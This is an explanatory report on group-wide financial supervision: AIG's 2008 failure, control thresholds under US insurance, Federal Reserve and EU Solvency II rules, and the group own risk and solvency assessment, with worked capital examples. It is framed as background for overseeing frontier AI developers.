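# Group-wide risk self-assessment and supervisory colleges, and their use for frontier AI developers

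## Why do supervisors assess a whole group as well as each company in it?

Group-wide supervision is the oversight of a set of connected companies as a whole, in addition to each company separately. Public authorities use it mainly in insurance and banking, where one business may consist of hundreds of companies in many countries and a loss in one can cause another to fail. The group must assess and report on its own risks. The authorities that oversee its parts coordinate through a lead authority and standing bodies called supervisory colleges. Much of the present system dates from the years after 2008, when the US government rescued American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance organisation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on subsidiaries, cloud partners, large investors and foreign affiliates,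 so experience in insurance and banking is relevant to how governments might oversee them.

### Companies, capital and supervisors

A legal entity, such as a company, is anything that the law treats as a person of its own, able to own property, owe money, sue and go bankrupt. When one company owns most or all of another's shares, the owner is the parent and the other is its subsidiary. A subsidiary's debts are its own, and its creditors usually cannot collect from the parent unless the parent has promised to pay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *Supervisory colleges* (2026), defines a branch as an operating entity that has no separate legal status and is an integral part of a foreign bank. A holding company is a parent whose main business is owning other companies. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controller. A group is a set of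 legally separate companies tied together by control or by other links that a law counts. The tests for control vary from law to law.

Capital is a company's assets minus what it owes. An insurer with assets of 500 and obligations of 400 has capital of 100, and it can lose that much before its policyholders are at risk. A company is solvent while its assets cover its obligations, and the law normally requires a margin on top. Liquidity means having cash on the day a payment falls due. A solvent company can still fail within a week if it cannot sell its assets fast enough.

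Supervisors monitor particular companies year after year. Their staff examine accounts and records, question managers, and can order changes before any customer has lost money. Legislatures, by contrast, write rules for everyone, and courts decide disputes that somebody brings to them, often after the damage is done. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts model laws that US states may adopt. Its *Proposed Financial Condition Examiners Handbook Additions* (2022) uses "regulation" to mean statutory requirements and "supervision" to mean continuing monitoring of an insurer's or a group's financial condition. US states rely on supervision for groups because examiners can adapt it to each group's size and complexity.

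Solo supervision covers a single legal entity. Consolidated supervision, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses the term, covers all the risks a bank runs, wherever it books them, including those in non-bank affiliates. US insurance supervisors do both. They assess the group from the bottom up through their work on each insurer, and from the top down by analyzing the holding company. The solo view remains necessary because a policyholder has a claim on one particular company, and money held elsewhere in the group may not be available to pay it.

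Insurers do part of this work themselves through an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which an insurer regularly examines its risks and works out how much capital it needs to bear them. A group ORSA covers the whole group. Large US insurers file a summary with their supervisors, who generally rely on it to judge a company's risk management, according to *The Next Iteration of Holding Company Regulation* (Rodgers 2020), an analysis for a trade association of mutual insurers.

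### How sound companies can make up an unsound group

A group can be in danger even when every company in it passes its own examination. The Toronto Centre's *Group Wide Consolidated Supervision in Bank and Financial Groups* lists contagion, double gearing (counting the same capital twice) and arbitrage among the risks that the traditional Basel framework for banks does not capture.

Contagion is the most obvious of these. A subsidiary that has lent money to its parent loses it if the parent fails, and a parent that has guaranteed a subsidiary's debts must pay them if the subsidiary cannot. Trouble can also spread without any contract, since customers who hear that one company is in trouble may pull their money out of others with the same name. An examiner who looks at one company can see the loan or guarantee in its accounts, but the value of either depends on the health of another company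 that the examiner does not supervise.

Adding up the capital that each company in a group reports can count the same money twice. Suppose a parent raises 100 from outside shareholders and spends it on new shares in its insurance subsidiary. The subsidiary now has 100 in cash and reports capital of 100. The parent has shares worth 100 and also reports capital of 100. The two reports total 200, but investors put in only 100, and only that 100 is available to cover losses to outsiders.

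| Situation | Parent reports | Insurer reports | Sum | Stands against outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent raises 100 from shareholders | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| The insurer then loses 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Parent borrows the 100 instead, no loss yet | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A loss of 60 in the insurer removes 60 from both sets of accounts, because the parent's shares in the insurer lose the same amount of value. If the parent is also an insurer with its own policyholders, and the law requires 80 of capital in each company, both pass before the loss. A supervisor of the whole group would cancel the parent's shares against the insurer's capital, find 100 where the two businesses need 160, and ask for another 60. The last row of the table is worse, because the group has no capital of its own even though the insurer looks exactly as strong as before. The parent will also press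 the insurer for dividends to pay the interest on its loan. These problems were known before 2008. *Supervision of Financial Conglomerates* (1999), published by the Joint Forum on Financial Conglomerates, set out principles and techniques for measuring the capital of groups that combine banking, insurance and securities business.

Arbitrage takes advantage of gaps between rules. If an insurer must hold capital against a certain promise but its sister company does not have to, the group saves money by having the sister company make the promise. The insurer's accounts then look safer, but the group carries the same risk with less capital to cover it.

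Assessing each company separately can also miss concentrations of risk across the group. One subsidiary may own bonds backed by mortgages, a second may guarantee such bonds for others, and a third may lend to builders. Each position can be modest, but a fall in house prices hits all three at once. If the parent holds 100 and has promised each subsidiary up to 50, each can truthfully report that it has support, but the parent will be 50 short if all three need the full amount at the same time.

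### AIG in 2008

AIG had customers in over 130 countries and more than $1 trillion in assets. Insurance brought in nearly 90 percent of its revenue from 2004 to 2006. Most of what follows comes from the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up to review the use of bailout money.

The trouble started in AIG Financial Products, a derivatives unit. It sold credit default swaps, in which it promised, for a regular fee, to pay the buyer if a bundle of loans or bonds defaulted beyond a set threshold. The parent guaranteed the unit's obligations in full, so buyers treated the unit's promises as AIG's own. AIG had the highest possible credit rating until 2005. At the peak in 2007, the swaps covered $527 billion of debt. About $72 billion of them were on bundles that mostly had exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Those swaps made up about 3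 percent of the unit's derivatives by face value but caused more than 90 percent of its valuation losses in 2007 and 2008.

The contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security, and the amount depended on the market value of the bundles, on their credit rating and on AIG's own rating. All of these fell, and by the end of September 2008 AIG had posted about $32 billion on these swaps. Actual defaults had little effect, as the unit's first loss from them, $15 million, came only in the last quarter of 2008.

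Meanwhile, an AIG affiliate was lending bonds owned by several of the group's US life insurers to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, which it invested. The borrowers could demand their cash back at very short notice, so most firms in this business keep it in short-term government debt. From late 2005, AIG instead put much of it into mortgage-backed securities. At its height in 2007, the US pool came to $76 billion, 60 percent of it in those securities. In December 2005, the derivatives unit had decided to stop writing new swaps on subprime mortgages because it thought lending standards were slipping. One part of the group was therefore buying into the mortgage market just as another stopped taking on new exposure to subprime loans. The Congressional Oversight Panel saw this as a failure to manage risk across the group, and noted that nobody could have judged AIG's total exposure without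 knowing how the swaps and the mortgage securities would move together.

On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and demands for collateral jumped. Between 12 and 30 September the borrowers of the insurers' bonds asked for about $24 billion of their cash back. The parent could not raise the money. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of its report on the crisis, most of the group's liquid assets were in the insurers, whose supervisors restricted transfers of cash to the parent. The supervisors were protecting policyholders, as solo supervision is meant to do, but this left the least cash in the parent, which had guaranteed the group's obligations.

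The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September 2008, and the government took a stake of about 80 percent. Federal assistance authorised for the group eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The rescue later produced unexpected financial returns for the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*.

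AIG had all the weaknesses described above, though some were greater than others. Contagion spread through the guarantee and through the group's reputation. In 2008 AIG put $4.4 billion into its foreign life insurers after falling share prices and publicity about the parent's cash problems left them short of capital. Many of the US insurers held shares in one another and counted them as regulatory capital. This double counting obscured the group's true position, but there is little sign that it caused the collapse, which resulted from a shortage of cash. The insurers' supervisors have argued that even the securities lending would have been survivable without the panic over the swaps. The Congressional Oversight Panel was sceptical, because part of their argument relied on help from the parent, whose money the derivatives unit also needed.

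### Who was watching

Supervision of AIG followed its legal entities.

| Part of AIG | Supervisor | What the supervisor covered |
|---|---|---|
| US insurers | Home state of each insurer; Texas, Pennsylvania, New York and Delaware coordinated by line of business | Each insurer, and the parent only where it affected the insurers |
| Insurers abroad | Authorities of each country | The companies in that country |
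| Derivatives unit | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), through the parent; the French bank supervisor for a French subsidiary of the unit | The unit's management and risk controls; federal law exempted the swaps themselves from regulation |
| Parent and whole group | OTS | The group, with the safety of AIG's savings bank as the legal aim |

The OTS, the US federal agency for savings banks (known as thrifts), supervised the whole of AIG because AIG had opened a thrift in 2000. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director testifying for the agency in *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, put the thrift's assets at $1.1 billion, roughly a thousandth of the group's. He argued that the law on thrift holding companies existed mainly to keep a parent from harming its thrift, and that the OTS never had the task of protecting the parent or the financial system. Other authorities supervised or licensed about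 85 percent of AIG, measured by capital, and the OTS relied on them for information about those parts. The OTS had a legal way to look further into those companies itself, but its staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that, to their knowledge, it never used it at AIG.

European supervisors relied on the OTS in turn. EU law required a foreign financial group to have a home supervisor equivalent to a European one. In January 2007 the French bank supervisor accepted the OTS in that role, which exempted the London-based derivatives unit from most British and European oversight. The OTS had lobbied for the role, but its former director, John Reich, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not understood its responsibilities.

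The agency saw parts of the problem. It examined the derivatives unit, criticised its stress testing and in 2007 advised it to revisit its models as the mortgage market worsened. That July, after a limited review, it concluded that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure, a week before the first large demand for collateral. In a letter of March 2008, quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), it warned that AIG's oversight of the unit lacked "critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity". It began a full review of the swaps only in September 2008, ten days before AIG asked for a rescue.

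Texas, the lead state supervisor of AIG's life insurers, found in mid-2007 that the lending pool held mortgage securities and pushed AIG to shrink the pool. In November 2007 the Texas supervisors described the problem, including $1 billion of unrealised losses, at AIG's supervisory college, a yearly meeting that the OTS had convened since 2006. They later raised it again with the OTS in private, but the OTS did not follow up. State supervision also had a gap, because the states coordinated within each line of insurance but did not review all of AIG's insurers together.

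AIG had a group supervisor and a college, but neither was enough, and the reasons are disputed. Finn blamed the OTS's narrow mandate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the claim that the OTS lacked authority over the derivatives unit, because OTS examiners had gone into the unit. The Commission put more weight on the agency's limited capacity and its failure to understand the job. Reich compared the agency to "a gnat on an elephant". Both explanations fit the record, but a wider mandate would have done little to help an agency that could not understand the swaps business.

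Official accounts differ on how much weak supervision was to blame for AIG's collapse. William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, told Congress in 2009 that the lack of effective consolidated supervision was a critical contributing factor. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought a better supervisor was unlikely to have prevented the collapse, because AIG's own managers did not understand the risks they were taking, but it held that the OTS had the power and the duty to make AIG limit those risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission mainly blamed AIG, for selling swaps without initial collateral, capital reserves or hedges, and the deregulation that allowed it.

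### The reforms that followed

Congress abolished the OTS. The Federal Reserve was to supervise AIG if regulators designated AIG as systemically important or if it again counted as the owner of a savings bank, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by SIGTARP, the inspector general for the bailout programme. The OTS had asked for a federal supervisor for groups that mainly sell insurance, with full enforcement powers over affiliates that no other authority supervises.

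Congress did not create one, and the larger changes for insurance groups came from the states. Rodgers describes state law before 2010 as regulating the insurers and watching for abuse by their affiliates. In 2010 the NAIC amended its model law on holding companies to let supervisors examine non-insurance affiliates and to require a yearly report on enterprise risk, known as Form F. The model law defines enterprise risk as anything involving an affiliate that is likely to have a material adverse effect on the insurer or its group unless it is remedied promptly. AIG's derivatives unit would have met that definition. Supervisory colleges and the ORSA model law came out of the same programme. In 2014 the NAIC added powers for a state to act as the supervisor of an entire international group, and in late 2015 it began work on a group capital calculation that adds up the capital held and required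 across all the affiliates.

International standards moved in the same direction when the Joint Forum revised its principles in 2012. According to the summary in Open Risk Manual's *BCBS JOINT29*, the principles now cover unregulated companies, off-balance-sheet activities and group-wide stress tests.

Insurers have objected to the cost. Rodgers argues that the reforms target a few very large and complex groups, and that Form F is of very little use to supervisors of small insurers and, for large ones, repeats what the ORSA already contains. His association represents the companies that pay for the filings, but his complaint about proportion is fair, since few insurers own anything like AIG's derivatives unit. The lead state, whose insurance supervisor coordinates oversight of a group active in several states, has to understand the risks in every company of the group. But the NAIC guidance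 gives it no authority over a bank, utility or securities firm that another agency regulates, and this limit on the new powers would have mattered in 2008.

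## Which companies count as part of a group?

AIG's derivatives unit was a subsidiary, so nobody disputed that it belonged to the group. Other companies are harder to classify. An investor may own a tenth of an insurer and also manage all its investments. Several insurers may share managers, computer systems and a brand even though no company owns them all. The group's boundary determines who must file reports, which companies supervisors can examine and whose capital counts toward the group's total.

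Supervisors usually start with the percentage of votes one company holds in another, because anyone can check it. But influence also comes from contracts, board seats and loans, so US insurance law, US banking law and EU insurance law all let supervisors consider more than the percentage. These laws set different percentage thresholds and differ on what must be proved and by whom.

### The 10 percent presumption in US insurance law

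The NAIC's model law, the *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021), defines affiliates by control, as does California's law on frontier AI developers. The act's term for a group is an "insurance holding company system", which consists of two or more affiliates, at least one of them an insurer. Every state has adopted the act in some form, but the law firm Kramer Levin notes that the text and its interpretation vary between states.

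The act defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of another person. A person can be an individual, a company, a trust or several of these acting together. The power may come from votes, a contract or another source, but it does not count as control if it comes from an ordinary commercial contract for goods or nonmanagement services, or only from holding an office such as chief executive.

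Power of this kind is hard to observe, so under the act supervisors presume control when someone owns, controls or holds proxies for 10 percent or more of a company's voting securities. Securities that convert into voting shares count too, so an investor cannot avoid the presumption by holding convertible bonds instead of shares.

An investor can rebut the presumption by filing a disclaimer of affiliation, which must disclose all its material relationships with the insurer and explain why they do not amount to control. A complete disclaimer takes effect automatically unless the state's insurance commissioner rejects it within 30 days, in which case the investor can demand a hearing. This rule favours the investor when the commissioner's department has too few staff to review disclaimers in time.

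The commissioner can also find that an investor with less than 10 percent has control, but must first give notice, offer a hearing and make specific findings of fact. The state therefore has to show that control exists when an investor is below 10 percent, while an investor above that threshold has to show that it lacks control.

Anyone who would gain control of an insurer must first get the commissioner's approval through an application called Form A, which covers the buyer's finances, source of funds and plans for the company. The group's reporting duties then fall on the ultimate controlling person, whom supervisors find by following the chain of control up to someone no one else controls. That can be an individual, such as a founder who owns the holding company. The chain can also branch. If ten unconnected investors each held 10 percent of an insurer, supervisors would presume that all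 ten had control until some of them filed disclaimers.

Some insurers have no shares. In a reciprocal exchange, policyholders insure one another, and a separate company called an attorney-in-fact runs the business under a power of attorney. A draft amendment that the NAIC released for comment in July 2026 would explicitly add attorney-in-fact contracts to the definition of control. The definition's general wording arguably covers them already, but the amendment would make it harder for an attorney-in-fact to argue that it only sells a service to the exchange.

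### How investors can stay below the line

The presumption depends on a firm's share of the votes, regardless of how much money it has invested. A private investment firm can therefore buy 9.9 percent of an insurer's votes, invest the rest of its money as loans or nonvoting shares that cannot be converted into voting shares, and sign a long contract to manage the insurer's assets. The firm would then earn fees on the whole portfolio and have a large influence on its risks, but no presumption would apply. A firm that needs more than 10 percent can still try to disclaim control.

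Supervisors know that investors can do this. In 2022 New York's insurance supervisor reminded the industry that a buyer of less than 10 percent may still be a controller and may have to file Form A, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *NAIC Continues to Refine Multiyear Work Plan to Expand Scrutiny*. NAIC committees have taken up the same issue. The reminder needed no new law, since the act already allowed a finding of control in fact. In practice, though, an investor that believes it is below the threshold files nothing, so the commissioner has to discover the arrangement before calling a hearing on it.

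### Votes, contracts and board seats in US bank rules

The Federal Reserve faces the same problem with investors in banks, and its rules are much more detailed. Under the regulation reproduced in Debevoise & Plimpton's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), a company controls a bank or another company if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of voting securities, or if it can decide the election of most of the directors. If neither test is met, the Federal Reserve decides from the facts of each case whether the investor has a "controlling influence".

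In 2020 the Federal Reserve set out how it would judge those facts. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020) describes a series of rebuttable presumptions with tiers at 5, 10 and 15 percent of votes. The table lists the main presumptions, from *Control proceedings* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Investor's share of a class of votes | Any one of these creates a presumption of control |
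|---|---|
| No minimum | A contract to direct the company's general management or core policies; one third or more of its total equity; consolidation of the company in the investor's accounts |
| 5% or more | A quarter or more of the board; power to make or block major decisions; the chief executive or two senior managers; business worth 10% or more of the company's revenues or expenses; a contractual right that significantly restricts its decisions |
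| 10% or more | A contest for board seats that would bring the investor to a quarter of the board; more than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company; business worth 5% or more, or on terms other than market terms |
| 15% or more | The chair of the board; one senior manager; business worth 2% or more |

An investor with more votes is allowed fewer other ties to the company. The limits on doing business with the company matter most for an investor that is also a large supplier or customer, as some investors in AI developers are. A company that buys a tenth of its inputs from a 5 percent shareholder may hesitate to oppose that shareholder, even if the shareholder has no seat on the board.

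A contractual right to restrict new lines of business, mergers, dividends or the hiring and pay of senior managers can create the presumption at 5 percent. Rights to receive ordinary financial reports, to be consulted from time to time, or to buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage generally do not. A non-voting board observer does not count as a director.

The one-third test closes part of the gap left by the insurance presumption. Total equity includes nonvoting shares, and the Federal Reserve may add debt that works like equity, such as an extremely long-term loan that ranks behind the company's other debts. An investor with few votes but a large share of total equity can therefore meet the test. Investors also cannot end their control simply by selling down to just under 25 percent. An investor that had control through its votes or its power over board elections within the past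 two years, and still has 15 percent, generally remains a presumed controller unless an unconnected owner has a majority.

An investor with less than 10 percent of each class of voting securities and none of the listed ties is presumed not to control the company. In other cases the Federal Reserve can send the investor a preliminary finding of control. The investor then has 30 days to contest it, apply for approval or offer a plan to end the relationship, and loses its right to a hearing if it does not answer. Under the insurance act, by contrast, a disclaimer of control takes effect if the state does not respond.

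### Groups in EU law, with and without a common owner

Solvency II, the EU's insurance law of 2009, defines a participation as ownership of 20 percent or more of another company's votes or capital. A group includes a parent, its subsidiaries and the companies in which any of them has a participation, so it can contain a company that the parent does not control. A company is normally a subsidiary if the parent has most of its votes, can appoint most of its board or dominates it under a contract. Supervisors can also treat a smaller holding as a participation if the owner has significant influence in practice, and treat a company as a parent if it has dominant influence over another.

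Mutual insurers belong to their policyholders and have no shares for a parent company to buy. They can form a group by contract if they have strong and lasting financial ties and one of them centrally coordinates the others and has dominant influence over their decisions. The group supervisor must approve the arrangement in advance and must also approve ending it.

These definitions missed some insurers that operated as a group in practice. Companies under unified management counted only if a contract, their articles of association or largely identical boards established the link. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Directive (EU) 2009/138/EC* (2026) describes "horizontal" groups with weak or no ownership links, including some whose holdings stay below the legal thresholds. The Commission does not say how many such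 groups exist.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) lets supervisors treat companies as a group if, in the supervisors' opinion, the companies are "managed on a unified basis". They must consider four factors:

- whether one person or company can influence another's decisions, for example through votes, board members or senior staff;
- whether one relies strongly on another, for example for financing, outsourced work or shared employees;
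- whether the companies coordinate their financial or investment decisions;
- whether they have coordinated strategies, operations or processes, including brands and sales channels.

The same factors apply when supervisors decide whether one company dominates another. *Solvency II* (2025), a legal briefing on the amendments, uses the term "anti-avoidance" for the power to name a dominant company as the parent.

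The Commission's regulation, adopted in July 2026, lists the evidence for each factor. Options and convertible instruments count as potential votes. Reliance can involve guarantees, securities lending or reinsurance, as well as shared software, employees or a brand, or the supply of essential technical information. Investment decisions count as coordinated if supervisors find two of three signs: joint decision-making bodies, similar investment strategies or exposures, and similar or coordinated dealings with supervisors.

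Some of these signs are weak. Independent insurers often buy the same government bonds, and they may hire the same consultants to respond to their supervisors. The Commission tells supervisors to judge the significance and continuity of the evidence and not to consider any factor in isolation, which should limit mistakes. It also lets them establish a factor from a single element. The outcome is therefore harder for an insurer to predict than under a 10 or 20 percent rule, but the test is also harder to avoid.

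A group without a common owner has no obvious company to hold responsible. The directive requires the group to designate one of its companies as the parent. If it doesn't, or if it picks one that would obstruct supervision, the group supervisor can choose the parent after consulting the other authorities. The supervisor compares the companies' premiums, the amounts they have set aside for claims and the number of insurers related to each. In exceptional cases, it can also require the group to create a holding company in the EU.

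### Keeping companies out of the group

A supervisor can also leave a company out of the group, for instance because it is too small to matter. The European Union amended its law because national supervisors had read this exception differently, and some exclusions had ended group supervision altogether or moved it down to an intermediate parent. Under the amended law, a company counts as negligible only if it is small relative to the group, removing it would not materially affect the group's solvency, and its risks to the group are immaterial. A supervisor cannot exclude the top company on this ground if doing so would make the group's solvency look materially better. If an exclusion would end group supervision, the supervisor must first consult the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and must review the decision every year.

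If a holding company describes its business as something other than insurance, another amendment lets supervisors disregard that description and look at what the company does. One part of the new test is whether insurance subsidiaries and related activities make up more than half of the company's equity, assets, revenue, staff or another measure the supervisor considers relevant.

EIOPA's *Final Report on Guidelines on exclusions from scope of group supervision* (2025), published on 5 December 2025, allows exclusions only in exceptional and justified circumstances. Where an exclusion would end group supervision, the earlier draft in EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Guidelines on exclusion of undertakings* (2025) rules it out if the company has material transactions with the group's insurers or coordinates their investment decisions. The draft also advises caution where the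 top company is a private equity firm or fund. Such an owner may change the insurer's investment strategy in ways that do not serve policyholders, and if it borrowed to buy the insurer, it may need the insurer's cash to repay the debt.

On the same day, EIOPA published its *Final report on revised Guidelines on treatment of related undertakings* (2025). The report updates the guidelines to reflect new rules on holdings in banks and other financial institutions, and cuts their number by a third. Both sets of guidelines apply from 30 January 2027. Member states must write the directive into national law by 29 January 2027 and apply it from the next day. Until then, the older definition of a group remains in use.

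### Internationally active groups and their head company

The largest cross-border insurers fall into a further category, the internationally active insurance group (IAIG). Under the NAIC model act, a group that includes a registered insurer is an IAIG if it meets all of these conditions:

- it writes premiums in at least three countries;
- at least 10 percent of its gross premiums come from outside the United States;
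- on a three-year rolling average, it has at least $50 billion in total assets or $10 billion in gross written premiums.

Alabama has enacted the same thresholds, according to the copy of its statute at Counsel Stack, a legal database. Under these thresholds, a US insurer with $200 billion in assets and 8 percent of its premiums abroad is not an IAIG. The cross-border conditions are based only on insurance premiums, so a foreign affiliate that writes none, like AIG's derivatives unit, adds to the group's assets but doesn't help it qualify as international.

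The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards, uses similar thresholds. Under its standards, supervisors start with the insurers and trace control upward to the legal entity that heads the group. The US act has no separate test for a head company and places most group duties on the ultimate controlling person. But it lets the lead state accept the group capital calculation from a controlling company lower in the chain, which is useful when the person at the top is an individual or a business mainly outside insurance.

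### One investor at 9, 15 and 30 percent

Suppose an investor buys shares in an insurer that has one class of shares and ten directors. The investor names one director and has an exclusive contract to manage the insurer's investments. It charges market rates, and its fees make up 6 percent of the insurer's yearly expenses. To compare the regimes, assume the investor also owns a bank, so that the Federal Reserve's rules apply, and the insurer could be in the United States or the EU.

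| Share of votes | NAIC model act | Solvency II | Federal Reserve rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | No presumption; the state may find control in fact | No participation by percentage; the supervisor may find influence | Depends on the exclusivity clause |
| 15% | Presumed control, which the investor can rebut | No participation by percentage; the supervisor may find influence | Presumed control, which the investor can rebut |
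| 30% | Presumed control, which the investor can rebut | Participation | Control |

At 9 percent, the contract matters more than the shares. A state commissioner would ask whether the investor only provides a service or in effect sets the insurer's policies. Full discretion over the portfolio, combined with a contract that the insurer cannot easily end, would point towards control. Under the bank rules, one board seat in ten and 6 percent of expenses are both below the limits for a 5 percent shareholder. But those rules list the right to restrict a company's choice of investment adviser as one that may create a presumption of control at 5 percent. If the exclusivity clause restricts that choice, the Federal Reserve would presume that the investor controls the insurer. Without the clause, it would presume that the investor does not.

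The investor holds 15 percent, which exceeds the state threshold, so it should have obtained approval or filed a disclaimer before it bought the shares. The disclaimer would have to disclose the board seat and the contract, the two facts that most weaken the claim that the investor lacks control. The Federal Reserve would presume control because the fees exceed the 2 percent limit for a shareholder of this size. In the EU, a purchase of 10 percent or more normally needs a supervisor's clearance, but the insurer would become part of the investor's group only if the supervisor found significant or dominant influence. From January 2027, the supervisor would weigh the board seat, the outsourced investment work and any coordination between the insurer's and investor's portfolios.

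At 30 percent, the stake conclusively counts as control under the Federal Reserve's rules because it exceeds 25 percent. State law still presumes control, as it did at 15 percent, and the investor could in principle rebut that presumption. Under Solvency II, the stake is now a participation. If the investor is an insurer, group supervision applies to the two companies together. If it is a private fund, 30 percent of the votes does not by itself make it a parent, and the supervisor would again have to show dominant influence. The same shares, board seat and contract could therefore place the insurer in the investor's group under US law but not under EU law.

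## How does a group carry out its own risk and solvency assessment?

Once the law has settled which companies belong to a group, one of them has to assess the whole group's risks. In the EU, this duty comes from Solvency II (*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009). Article 45 requires every insurer to carry out an ORSA, and Article 246 extends the duty to the company that heads the group, which may be an insurer with stakes in other companies or a holding company. The group supervisor reviews the result.

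An insurer uses its ORSA to estimate the capital it needs and to check that it will keep meeting the legal requirements for capital and for the money it sets aside to pay claims. It also examines whether its risks differ from the assumptions behind its Solvency Capital Requirement, the main capital requirement in EU insurance law. For instance, an insurer that covers floods in a single valley may need more capital than a formula designed for typical insurers would give.

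EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* have applied since January 2016, and national supervisors must follow them or say why they don't. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) explains each guideline. EIOPA lets insurers choose their methods and the order of work, but the tasks fall into seven steps.

| Step | Who is responsible | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
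| Fix the scope | Parent; its board approves the ORSA policy | Processes, methods, timing, events that trigger an extra ORSA |
| Collect each company's risks | Each insurer for itself; parent for companies with no ORSA | Each risk, and how the company manages it |
| Add group risks | Parent | Risks specific to the group and links between companies |
| Run scenarios | Parent, with its board challenging the assumptions | Tests used, assumptions, effect on the results |
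| Compare capital needed, available and movable | Parent | Sources of capital, obstacles to moving it, planned transfers |
| Take the result to the board | Parent's board | The board's challenge, its conclusions, action plans |
| Report | Parent | Internal report for staff; supervisory report for the group supervisor |

### Fixing the scope

The parent has to cover the material risks of every company in the group. Some of those companies have no supervisor and produce no ORSA, so the parent must assess their risks itself. A business like AIG's derivatives unit would clearly be in scope. EIOPA expects the depth of the assessment to depend on each company's role. One unregulated company may only hold shares in others, while another may set the whole group's strategy.

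EU law does not require an ORSA from a group's companies outside the EU, but the parent must include their material risks in the group's assessment and treat their business consistently with its European business. Local rules may restrict or delay what a foreign subsidiary can send to its parent, and the parent has to take this into account in the assessment. Banks and other regulated affiliates count in proportion to the group's share in them.

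The group must carry out an ORSA at least once a year, and another immediately after any significant change in its risks. A new line of business, a transfer of policies to another insurer or a major change in reinsurance can each trigger one. The group lists these triggers in its policy in advance, which makes it harder for managers to decide after a bad quarter that nothing significant has happened.

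### From each company's risks to the group's

Each insurer lists the material risks from all its assets and obligations, including guarantees and other commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. It also lists risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to its reputation. For each risk, it decides whether to hold capital, reduce the risk in another way, such as through reinsurance, or do both, and it records why. In its own ORSA, the insurer must also consider group risks that could materially affect it, so the parent has to share information with the insurer as well as receive it.

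The parent has to do more than compile these assessments, because subsidiaries may have different strategies and plan over different periods, and some risks appear only when the companies are viewed together. EIOPA's examples include contagion, the complexity of the group's structure, and loans, reinsurance and outsourcing between affiliates. Suppose two insurers each reinsure half of their storm losses with a sister company. Each can truthfully report that it has passed on half of its risk, but the group still holds all of it unless the sister company reinsures its share with an outsider. Similarly, five insurers may rely on one affiliate's computer system to pay claims, and each may plan to borrow staff from the others during an outage. That plan would not work if all five lost the system at once.

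### Running scenarios

In a stress test, the parent assumes a severe event, such as a costly storm during a fall in share prices, and works out the effect on the group. In a reverse stress test, the parent starts from failure and looks for events that could cause it. The parent has to consider at least the period covered by its business plan, so the tests must also allow for planned growth and new products.

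The results often depend on what the parent assumes managers would do after a large loss, such as selling a subsidiary or issuing new shares. EIOPA requires the parent to assess whether such actions would work in a crisis. The parent must also consider that other companies may be trying to raise capital at the same time, which is likely after a shock to the whole market.

Some insurers will also have to consider risks to the wider financial system. EIOPA's *Final Report on draft RTS on macroprudential analyses in ORSA and PPP* (2025) proposes that supervisors select them using both a threshold of €20 billion in assets and risk-based criteria. Supervisors would study these insurers' analyses in aggregate and give insurers feedback. This could reveal, for example, that many groups plan to sell the same bonds in a crisis, which no single group could learn from its own ORSA.

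### Comparing the capital needed with the capital that can move

A group might consist of three insurers, each of which has worked out how much capital it needs to absorb the losses of a very bad year.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | Sum of the three | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 171 |
| Capital held | 90 | 70 | 100 | 260 | 260 |
| Difference | −10 | −10 | +40 | +20 | +89 |

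The group needs less than the sum because the three insurers are unlikely to have their worst year at the same time. This is diversification. A common way to estimate it uses correlations, which measure how closely losses move together. A correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. With a correlation of 0.25 between each pair of insurers, the calculation is:

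√(100² + 80² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × (100×80 + 100×60 + 80×60)) = √29,400 ≈ 171

The result depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.5 the group would need 197, and at 1 it would need the full 240. Nobody can observe the right value directly, and losses that looked unrelated for years may occur together in a crisis. A draft revision of the NAIC's ORSA Guidance Manual, included in *Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2022), describes the relationships between risks as among the hardest things for an insurer to model and warns that past data are not always the best guide.

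If a group calculates its solvency from consolidated accounts, Article 246 requires the parent to give the group supervisor a "proper understanding" of the difference between the sum of the insurers' Solvency Capital Requirements and the group's own requirement. In this example, the difference is 69. In a real group, part of it may come from internal loans and reinsurance, which can add to one company's requirement but cancel out across the group. The rest comes from diversification, and EIOPA expects the parent to analyse whether the diversification effect it assumes is reasonable for the group's risks. A useful account would explain why the parent chose 0.25 and how much capital the group would need if that figure were wrong.

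The group holds 260, which is 89 more than the 171 it needs, but A and B are each short by 10. C has 40 more than it needs and could pay 20 of that to the parent as a dividend. The parent could then put 10 into each of A and B by buying new shares. All three would meet their needs, and C would still hold 80 against a need of 60.

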